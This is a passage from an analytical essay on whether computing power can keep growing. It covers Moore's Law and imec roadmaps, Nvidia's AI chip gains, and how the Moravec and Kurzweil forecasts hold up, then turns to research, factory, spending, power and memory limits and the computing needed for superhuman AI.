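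A 3.2-fold gain in twelve years is about one doubling every seven years. Most of the gain comes from the complementary FET, or CFET. A logic gate needs two complementary types of transistor, which now sit side by side, and a CFET stacks one on top of the other. Imec's September 2026 article *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* gives A7, the generation between A10 and A5, as the most likely starting point for CFETs.

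Reports give different dates for this. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) puts A7 in 2033, while Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* puts it in 2034 and A3 in 2040. With the later date for A3, density doubles every eight years instead of every seven, so the difference hardly matters here. It is more worrying that the dates have slipped. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* covers an earlier version of the roadmap, which had A7 arriving around 2030. Its *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* covers another, which had CFETs arriving a generation sooner, in 2028.

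Gate pitch can shrink more slowly even if engineers have not reached a limit. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum post, reports that the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems has delayed several of its targets partly because better design and packaging have made shrinking less necessary. For example, moving the power lines to the back of the chip frees space for signal wires on the front. imec also plans to stack whole layers of circuits, which the cell area in the table does not account for.

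### The cost of a transistor

Moore's 1965 argument depended on a falling cost per component. Packing more transistors into each unit of chip area lowers the cost per transistor only if density rises faster than the price of that area. If density rises by 15 per cent, for example, a price increase of more than 15 per cent makes each transistor more expensive.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that chips cost more to manufacture per unit of area than they used to, while the energy savings from new hardware have slowed. At an industry conference in December 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which the cost per transistor stopped falling around the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s. Companies keep wafer prices secret, so such figures are estimates. If they are right, the falling cost that Moore originally gave as the reason for growth ended over a decade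 ago, and customers now pay for denser chips because they are faster or use less power.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia's AI chips became about a thousand times faster over the same decade. The K20X, a graphics chip released in November 2012, performed 3.94 trillion operations a second, and the H100 of 2022 reaches 4,000 trillion. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, divides the gain into four factors.

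| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 |
| More work per instruction | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |

- **Shorter numbers.** The K20X calculated with 32-bit numbers, because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific work. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so the H100 can use 8 bits. To multiply two numbers, a circuit has to combine every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the length cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter.
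- **More work per instruction.** On an older manufacturing process that Dally uses for comparison, fetching and decoding an instruction takes 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one multiplication and addition takes 1.5. Nearly all the energy therefore goes into administration. Since 2017 a single instruction has been able to multiply two small tables of numbers, which takes 128 operations and 110 picojoules. The total energy per operation drops from about 16 picojoules to 1.1.
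- **Smaller transistors.** The chips moved from the 28-nanometre generation to the 5-nanometre one.
- **Skipping zeros.** If programmers set half the numbers in a network to zero in a regular pattern, the chip can leave out those multiplications. A network without such zeros gets no benefit.

The thousandfold gain therefore compares 32-bit operations with 8-bit operations, and the H100 skips half of the 8-bit ones. The next table lists the H100's speed under several ways of counting operations, using figures from Dally and from Epoch AI's *Peak performance hardware on different precisions*.

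| Type of operation on the H100 | Operations per second | Compared with the K20X at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 6.7×10^13 | 17 times |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 9.9×10^14 | 250 times |
| 8-bit, matrix circuits | 2×10^15 | 510 times |
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | 4×10^15 | 1,020 times |

For the same kind of calculation on the same kind of circuit, the H100 is 17 times as fast, a doubling about every 2.4 years. It has 6.3 times as many arithmetic units, and its clock runs 2.7 times faster. (Graphics chips started from a low clock rate, so they still had room to raise it.)

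Dally's factor of 2.5 gives smaller transistors too little credit because he measures their contribution by performance per watt. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, about 11 times as many. The H100 chip is 1.45 times as large and fits nearly 8 times as many transistors into the same area. Without the extra transistors, it would have had no room for the matrix circuits. The H100 also draws 700 watts, three times as much as the K20X, which none of the four factors covers. The split is useful as a rough guide to where engineers found their gains, but no exact division exists.

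In a lecture in Singapore for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) put the total gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years. He attributed a factor of 32 to shorter numbers, 3 to smaller transistors, 2 to skipping zeros and 2 to using two pieces of silicon, which leaves about 13 for better instructions. The last fivefold gain therefore came from moving from 8-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, which doubled the speed, and from counting two chips as one, which doubled it again. Smaller transistors contributed a factor of only 1.2.

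Neither doubling will be easy to repeat. A 4-bit number can shrink to 2 bits and then to 1, so at most two halvings remain. Dally hopes to use the bits more efficiently instead. One proposal is to store numbers as their logarithms, which reduces the largest rounding error of a 4-bit number from 13 to 9 per cent and turns multiplication into addition. Chips could also skip more zeros.

Journalists named the rapid growth in AI chip performance Huang's law, after Nvidia's head. On Dally's data, performance rose 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020, doubling every 11 months. Dally expects the pace to continue, Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's own blog. Steve Roddy, a chip industry executive, thought the growth could stall within a decade, according to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. Roddy's view fits the recent gains, since each came from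 a different idea and most of those ideas can be used only once or twice.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

Computing power per dollar is the most relevant measure for the forecasters. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still reports that it doubled every 1.7 years for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits scores no better. The 1.7-year figure therefore understates the improvement for anyone who can use shorter numbers.

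Over a longer period the pace is similar. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with the GB300 of 2025, which costs 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, doubling every 1.8 years. Epoch AI's older study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

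Gains have been a little slower when numerical precision is held fixed. In *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, Ponce plots the best graphics chips by operations per second per 2024 dollar. This rose from about 500 million for Nvidia's GTX 280 in 2008 to more than 50 billion for AMD's RX 7900 XTX in 2022, doubling every 2.2 years. The data, from Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), cover peak speed on 32-bit numbers and purchase price, but exclude electricity and cooling.

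The price-performance of graphics chips has doubled roughly every two years since 2008, matching Moore's interval well after Dennard scaling ended. The pace has not clearly sped up, though Kurzweil's theory requires it to. The recent estimate of a 1.7-year doubling time has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes two years.

Chip prices also include profit. In Epoch AI's comparison, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, while Nvidia's GB300 gives 2.3 times as much. But the comparison uses Google's cost of obtaining its chip and the price Nvidia's customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Competition could therefore make computing cheaper for a while without better technology, but only until the profit margins are gone.

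Energy efficiency has grown at nearly the same pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that efficiency doubles every two years and that the H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still reports an improvement of about 40 per cent a year, but demand for computing has grown faster. Ho and colleagues' limit leaves room for nine more doublings in conventional silicon. These would take about 18 years if the current pace holds, or 24 at the slower rate Ho and colleagues estimate.

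### Scoring Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec forecast that home computers costing about $1,000 would reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2×10^16 calculations per second in 2023, and his fitted curve gives 10^17 for 2026. Both used dollars from around 2000, so their $1,000 is roughly $2,000 today.

The GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending on AI chips that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000. The table shows how much computing power $2,000 buys at that price, based on the chip's peak speed without the gain from skipping zeros in calculations.

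| Length of the numbers | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Below Kurzweil's 10^17 by a factor of | Kurzweil's curve was at this level in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 3.8×10^12 | 26 times too slow | 26,000 | 2012 |
| 16 bits | 1.2×10^14 | Just reached | 840 | 2017 |
| 8 bits | 2.4×10^14 | 2.4 times faster | 420 | 2018 |
| 4 bits | 7.1×10^14 | 7 times faster | 140 | 2019 |

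Moravec's forecast looks even more accurate when tested against a consumer chip. The GB300 has few circuits for 32-bit arithmetic, but the RX 7900 XTX, a gaming graphics card, delivered more than 50 billion 32-bit operations per second for each 2024 dollar of its price. At that rate, the equivalent of $1,000 in 1997 bought about 10^14 operations per second. By this measure, hardware met his target in 2022, near the beginning of the decade he had named.

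Moravec was right partly because people changed the kind of chip they used. Computing per dollar doubled nearly 20 times from the Gateway computer of 1997 to the RX 7900 XTX. About 13 of those doublings came before the GTX 280 of 2008 and include the one-time jump from ordinary processors to graphics chips. Without that jump, he would have been wrong so far. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per clock cycle at 5 gigahertz, performs 3.2×10^11 instructions per second, about 300 times fewer than his estimate requires. It seems fair to count graphics chips, though, because Moravec based his estimate on programs that find edges in images, and that work divides easily among thousands of small units.

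Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 has failed on the terms he set. Using 4-bit numbers is generous to him but reasonable, because he was counting the simple operations of neural networks. Even so, the GB300 is about six years behind his curve. The gap is growing, because his curve now doubles every 11 months, while the performance of AI chips per dollar doubles every 20 months. If that 20-month pace continues, $1,000 in his dollars will buy 2×10^16 operations per second in about 2034 at 4 bits, or 2038 at 16 bits.

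Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, lowers the target. In 2005 he had estimated the brain at 10^16 operations per second by assuming that neurons fire about a hundred times a second. He now cites research finding that they usually fire closer to once a second, and takes 10^14 as the brain's likely maximum, the same as Moravec's figure. On the new target, $1,000 already buys the hardware for one brain.

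Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's computing power has a good basis in biology, and he had said the earlier figure was deliberately high. But the change makes the target a hundred times easier to reach, which saves about 11 years at the present pace. The best current estimate is the right one for judging whether the brain's computing power is now affordable, while a test of how well Kurzweil predicts the growth of computing has to use his original curve, which was too steep.

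### Is Moore's Law dead?

The same record supports several readings, depending on which quantity is measured. By December 2023 even Gelsinger, who had disputed Huang's claim that the law was dead, said the number of transistors was now doubling closer to every three years. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* concluded from an imec roadmap that the law was still "alive and kicking". In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson and colleagues at MIT argued that progress would have to come from other parts of the machine.

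| Reading | Quantity behind it | Recent record |
|---|---|---|
| The law is dead (Huang) | Cost per transistor | Roughly flat since the early 2010s |
| It has slowed (Gelsinger) | Transistors in a processor | Doubles in about three years, by his estimate |
| It is alive (PC Gamer) | New manufacturing generations | One every two or three years, with smaller gains |
| Progress has moved elsewhere (Leiserson and colleagues) | Speed of a finished program | Varies widely from program to program |

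In 2022, Huang responded to complaints about the price of Nvidia's new graphics cards by saying that a wafer of silicon had become far more expensive. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the evidence on cost per transistor supports him. Computing has nevertheless kept getting cheaper, as Nvidia's own chips show.

Gelsinger was trying to win customers for Intel's factories. He had predicted in 2022 that a single product would hold a trillion transistors by 2030, up from about 100 billion, which requires a doubling every 2.4 years. Blackwell's 208 billion in 2024 is slightly ahead of that schedule. The prediction counts the transistors on all the pieces of silicon in a package, so it can come true even if the number on one piece, which is what Moore counted, grows much more slowly.

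PC Gamer's reading is the hardest to defend. A roadmap with a new generation every few years shows that manufacturers have plans, but the dimensions on imec's 2026 roadmap imply that density will double only about every seven years. imec is more careful, conceding in *Is Moore's law dead?* that the law may be slowing in its traditional sense and putting its hopes in new materials, better design and other changes. John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford, also showed in a 2026 lecture that the time between generations is increasing, while the peak performance of single AI chips still grows at Moore's old rate.

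Leiserson and colleagues' best evidence is a software experiment in which they multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers. A simple Python program took about seven hours. Rewriting it in C made it 47 times faster. Using all 18 of the computer's cores, arranging the data to suit its memory and choosing the processor's special instructions cut the time to 0.41 seconds. The total gain was about 60,000-fold, or 16 doublings, with no change to the hardware. But the final program ran at about 40 per cent of the machine's peak speed, so only about one more doubling was possible. The researchers expected such gains to be uneven and sporadic, unlike the steady improvement that smaller transistors used to bring to every program.

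Some companies want to replace Moore's Law with a new measure of progress. Huawei, which export controls bar from buying the most advanced chip-printing machines, argued for one in 2026. Engineers may well need a new measure, because so much of the gain now comes from packaging and design. But it is of little use for judging a forecast unless someone also calculates it for the past decades on which the forecast is based.

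Some earlier predictions were too pessimistic and others too optimistic. *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (Physics Today, 2016) reported that the industry's 2015 roadmap expected shrinking transistors to be no longer economical by 2021. Manufacturers have since introduced several denser generations, though gate pitch has hardly changed. In *Five trends will shape future semiconductor technology landscape*, imec engineers expected density to roughly follow Moore's Law for another eight to ten years, which already looks too optimistic. Kurzweil had said that Moore's Law would end by 2019 and that computing would keep getting cheaper by other means, which is close to what Huang says now. But Kurzweil expected those other means to bring faster progress than smaller transistors had, and so far they have only about kept up the old pace.

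## What each doubling costs in research, money and energy

The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips still doubles about every two years, but each doubling takes chip makers more research and money than the last. AI companies' total computing power has grown much faster than that because they have also bought more chips. Researchers, money or electricity could run short long before atoms do, so the finite-resources objection applies to the next ten years as well as the next two centuries.

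### Eighteen times as much research

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

Research effort rose 18-fold, but chips kept improving at nearly the same rate. If research productivity had stayed constant, they would have improved 18 times as fast, so productivity must have fallen 18-fold.

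In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues explain how they measured effort between 1971 and 2014:

1. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used the share of patents that concerned semiconductors to estimate how much of the budget went to chips.
2. They divided the total by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired, so it also includes spending on laboratories and materials.
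3. They did not measure the output of the research year by year. They assumed that transistor counts doubled every two years throughout.

Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 7 per cent a year (18^(1/43) = 1.07), and research productivity fell by 6.5 per cent a year. (Bloom and colleagues give 6.8 per cent because they use continuous compounding.) Research effort therefore doubled about every ten years. Transistor counts doubled five times in the same period, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before.

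The factor of 18 depends heavily on whose research is counted. If each company's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, the factor drops to 8. Giving less weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips raises it to 26, and counting Intel alone raises it to 347. The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry because Intel was a start-up in 1971, with 0.4 per cent of the research spending in the sample. Missing data on other early companies would also exaggerate the increase. But even a factor of 8 means that research productivity fell by almost 5 per cent a year.

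Doubling the number of researchers may also produce less than twice as many ideas, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. If ideas grew only with the square root of research effort, the 18-fold rise in effort would count as a 4.2-fold rise. Bloom and colleagues consider this correction extreme, and research productivity would still show a clear decline with it.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to using steady doubling as the baseline for research productivity. After 25 doublings, chips are over 32 million times as dense, and the next doubling has to add as much density as all the earlier ones together, so the need for many more researchers is hardly surprising. Measured by transistors added, research productivity has soared. Two-year doublings from 1971 to 2014 multiply the transistor count by 3 million, so a unit of research effort added about 165,000 times as many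 transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. This is a fair objection to the word "harder" in the title *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* But forecasters extrapolate doublings, so they need to know how much research each doubling takes. The blog Nintil likewise describes the method as measuring the research needed for the same yearly progress, and mentions a follow-up study that found a similar pattern outside the United States.

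The assumption of steady output could bias the result in either direction. If growth in transistor counts has slowed, as Koomey finds, research productivity has fallen further than estimated. But some of the research went into saving energy and into instructions that do more work, which transistor counts leave out, so productivity may have fallen less.

If the trend holds, the industry can afford it for another decade. Five more doublings in ten years would require twice as much research effort, and TSMC alone expects its sales to grow by 44 per cent in 2026. A century of doublings at that rate would require more than 800 times as many researchers, which is not feasible unless machines do the research.

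The argument for a speed explosion left out how much the work per doubling grows, and the estimate fills that gap. If each doubling takes 14 per cent more work than the last, Yudkowsky's four years to infinite speed become 4.7, and even the Intel figure gives only 5.8. Rising research effort is therefore a weak objection to that argument.

### Factories and printing machines

Moore attributed Rock's law, that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. According to Conversable Economist (2025), TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue on factories and equipment, and research often brings the total to between 40 and 60 per cent.

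Costs have risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts. A new factory cost about $1 billion in 1996, so at the law's rate of one doubling every four years it would have cost about $150 billion by 2025. Morphy, in *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, reports that the consulting firm IBS estimates the cost of a 2-nanometre factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month at $28 billion. That is one doubling every six years, though factories differ in size and neither figure allows for inflation. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds a similar pace, with the same capacity costing $16 billion for the 5-nanometre generation, which went into production in 2020, and $28 billion to $30 billion for the 2-nanometre one.

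Factory costs have risen faster than transistor density. IBS estimates that a 2-nanometre factory costs 40 per cent more than a 3-nanometre one with the same capacity, while density rises by only about 15 per cent. The capital cost per transistor therefore rises by roughly a fifth.

The price of printing machines has risen at least as fast. When Moore spoke in 2003, one cost more than $10 million. The Dutch company ASML is now the only supplier of machines for the finest circuits. It charges about $200 million for its standard model and $400 million for the next generation, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. The new machines print features about 40 per cent smaller, so one manufacturing step can replace several. TSMC had doubted they were worth the price but has now committed to using them from 2030, and Samsung and SK Hynix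 plan to start in 2028.

Higher costs stop the doubling only if sales don't cover them, and sales currently do. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* puts TSMC's 2026 capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $47 billion, so the budget is about a third of a year's revenue at that rate, near the bottom of the usual range. But much of that revenue comes from AI, so the money for denser chips now depends on how long AI companies can keep increasing their purchases.

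### Where the growth in AI computing came from

OpenAI drew attention to those purchases in its 2018 article *AI and Compute*, which reported that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The period ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Epoch AI now leaves out AlphaGo Zero and a related program because most of their computing went into simulating games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

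OpenAI's pace did not last. Eight more years at that pace would have multiplied the computing used in a training run by about 300 million. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, which would multiply it by about 390,000 over eight years.

Epoch AI divides the growth since 2018 into three parts. The shares in the last column use logarithms, because the factors multiply.

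| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doubling time | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.3 years | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 1.6 years | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 2 years | 27% |

The product is a 3.6-fold increase each year, while a direct estimate for the same period gives a 4.2-fold increase. The estimates differ because Epoch AI lacks one or more of the figures for many models.

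The growth can also be split into higher spending and better performance per dollar. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and chips' performance per dollar has recently improved by 49 per cent a year. Together these give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold yearly growth in computing since 2020. By either split, better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth, and the rest comes from paying to use more chips for longer.

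Training runs cannot keep getting longer. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or wait and start with better ones. If L is the length of the run in years and r the rate at which chips and methods improve, the result is proportional to

L × e^(−rL),

which is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for the same result threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold. This makes r = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4, so the best run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends the largest runs reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

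If the other two factors stayed the same, the computing used for training would then grow only 2.4-fold a year. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips in a run 2.6-fold each year instead of 1.7-fold.

### When spending reaches the size of the economy

Suppose that the computing a company uses grows fourfold a year while price-performance improves 1.4-fold. Its spending must then grow by a factor of 4/1.4 = 2.86 a year. If it spends S now, the time until it spends W is

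ln(W/S) / ln(2.86) years.

It takes 11.1 years for $1 billion to grow to the size of the world economy, about $120 trillion. The table shows how this time changes with the two growth rates.

| Yearly growth in computing | Yearly gain in price-performance | Yearly growth in spending | $1 billion reaches 1% of the world economy | $1 billion reaches all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.86-fold | 6.8 years | 11.1 years |
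| 4-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold | 10.2 years | 16.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.79-fold | 12.2 years | 20.2 years |
| 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | None | Never | Never |

Even if price-performance doubled every year, which is close to what Kurzweil expected, the limit would come only six years later. Forecasters such as Moravec relied on the case in the last row, where a $1,000 computer can keep improving for as long as chips do, without anyone spending more.

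The AI industry as a whole already spends much more than the company in the example. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that yearly capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. If spending grew 2.86-fold a year from $1 trillion, it would equal world output in under five years. According to the newsletter, fourfold growth in the world's AI computing would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

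The leading companies can postpone this limit by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 per cent of it at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 per cent and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80 per cent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total.

### What companies spent in 2026

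Spending by the largest cloud companies rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Analysts generally expect it to reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion until 2030.

If the analysts are right, growth in computing will slow sharply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, which is about the combined effect of a 70 per cent rise in spending and a 49 per cent gain in price-performance (1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5). With flat spending, the computing power added each year would grow by only 49 per cent, little more than the pace of Moore's Law.

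Forecasters have so far underestimated the boom in data-centre spending. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the research firm Dell'Oro expected worldwide spending to pass $1 trillion in 2026, after predicting a year earlier that this would happen by 2029. The credit-rating agency Moody's expected six companies to invest $500 billion in data centres in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody's says* (2026). By late 2026, Moody's put the same companies' capital spending for the year at $800 billion, though this may include more than data centres. Forecasts over very short periods have been more accurate. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the actual figure as $156.1 billion.

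These errors are a reason to doubt the predicted plateau, but they do not show that spending can keep growing at 70 per cent a year. The companies' $800 billion of spending already exceeds their cash flow after dividends, which was $644 billion in the twelve months to June, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). Five of the six companies together also had about $770 billion of debt and $2.8 trillion of further commitments, including $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun.

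Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the capital spending of five large technology companies was growing by 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by 23 per cent. It projected that spending would catch up with cash flow around the third quarter. By November, Microsoft was the only one of the four largest spenders whose cash flow still exceeded its capital spending, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Epoch AI's trend had implied that Alphabet and Meta would not reach that point until 2027.

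Growth now depends more on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that they are willing to lend, using Anthropic as a case study. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans for it. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the sale, backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the backed debt but demanded 8.5 per cent on the remaining $4.5 billion, which is repaid last.

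The case shows that a fast-growing company can borrow several times its yearly revenue. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because the suppliers that guarantee the loans also depend on AI. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic's ability to pay, the resale value of the chips and the suppliers' profits could all fall at once. Moody's expects more of the risk to move to banks and private lenders, and warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow spending.

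### Power, memory and packaging

Data centres and their grid connections can take years to build, even when the money is available. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years to build. Connecting it to the grid can take longer. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that the wait can last years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European centres, so several American projects plan to generate their own power. In early 2026 Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders that it could not fulfil for lack of power, according to Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026).

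Demand for power grows more slowly than computing because chips become about 40 per cent more efficient each year. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, electricity use grows 2.5/1.4 = 1.8-fold. At that rate, electricity use grows a hundredfold in eight years. Forethought estimates that this increase would bring AI to between 10 and 30 per cent of the world's electricity. Total electricity supply could therefore become a limit in the 2030s, well before the supply of sunlight does.

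The power needs of the largest AI sites have grown slightly faster than projected. Human Progress quotes a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019, which found that the power needs of the largest doubled every year and would reach 9 gigawatts in 2030 if the trend continued. Projected backwards from 2030, that trend gives 0.6 gigawatts for 2026, but the largest AI data centres are now approaching 1 gigawatt.

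AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which few factories supply. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and advanced packaging joins this memory to the processor on a thin base of silicon. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both, according to Epoch AI, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor production. They could therefore obtain up to eight times as many processors by outbidding the makers of phones and other products, but more memory and packaging have to come from new factories.

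Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory has since become scarce. It made up 63 per cent of an AI chip's component costs in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Manufacturers have already sold nearly all the memory they will make for AI in 2027 and 2028.

### Which limit comes first

In August 2026 Epoch AI judged that finance was unlikely to be the first limit on the leading companies in the near term. Moody's also expects demand to hold up in 2027, and says that shortages of chips and power will make American data centres slower and more expensive to build than planned. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which supports both views, because rents should have fallen if buyers had been running out of money.

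Money will probably become the limit later. IT-Online's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026) reports that the rating agency S&P expects six large companies to spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027, and not to recover until 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that growth in capital spending will slow from 2028. JPMorgan likewise expects AI spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off. But earlier forecasts were too low because forecasters also assumed that spending would stop growing once it became very large. The cash-flow figures are a better reason to expect a slowdown, because they show how much of the growth companies must now finance with outside money.

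### Whether higher prices and better AI can pay for more growth

Economists usually answer fears of scarcity by arguing that shortages raise prices and high prices attract new supply. The chip industry has responded this way. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five. Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to invest $85 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion. Supply can also rise quickly once factories exist. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

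The reply works better over five years than over one or two, because new factories need ASML's standard machines, which are almost sold out through 2027. High prices also cannot increase the total amount of money in the economy, so they do not remove the limit in the spending example.

Efficiency gains let the industry do more with each unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference reflects improvements in memory and in communication between chips, which a count of arithmetic operations doesn't measure. Better training methods add a further gain each year, though its 90 per cent interval is wide, from twofold to sixfold.

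But greater efficiency has not reduced spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. As AI gets cheaper to run, people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that demand for language models' output was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Efficiency therefore helps anyone who needs a fixed amount of computing, such as enough to match a brain, more than it helps an industry whose demand keeps growing.

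AI might also do the research that keeps chips improving. To offset the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured, it would have to raise the output of a fixed research budget by about 7 per cent a year. AI companies report much larger gains in their own work, but there is still little public evidence of such gains in chip design, and gains in programming do not necessarily carry over to laboratories that test new materials.

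The evidence that AI raises income is stronger for AI companies than for the economy as a whole. Anthropic's revenue rose from a yearly rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Its spending on computing also rose, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Such revenue can support several more years of growth, since $47 billion is a tiny share of world output. Sustaining fourfold growth in the industry's total computing would require AI to make the whole economy grow much faster, and Moody's does not expect AI to raise economy-wide productivity substantially in 2027.

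## How much computing superhuman AI needs

Superhuman AI takes only a finite number of doublings, so the finite-resources objection defeats the forecast only if growth stops before the last of them. If C is the computing available in 2026, R the amount that superhuman AI requires and T the doubling time in years, computers reach the requirement in the year

2026 + T × log₂(R/C).

| Requirement compared with 2026 | Doublings | One doubling a year | One every three years | One a year, stopping after five |
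|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 5 | 2031 | 2041 | 2031 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 2036 | 2056 | Never |
| 1 million times | 20 | 2046 | 2086 | Never |
| 1 trillion times | 40 | 2066 | 2146 | Never |

If each doubling takes three times as long, computing power will take three times as long to reach R, the level superhuman AI needs, but it will still reach it. If growth stops after five doublings, computing power will fall short only if R is more than 32 times the present level. Critics therefore need an estimate of R as much as forecasters do, and few of them offer one.

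### Running a mind

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing that it takes to run a mind. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, went over the question again for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with advice from more than 30 experts. The main methods were:

- **Mechanisms.** Modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does takes between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second.
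- **Functions.** One can scale up from a part of the brain whose work machines already do, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gives this less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.
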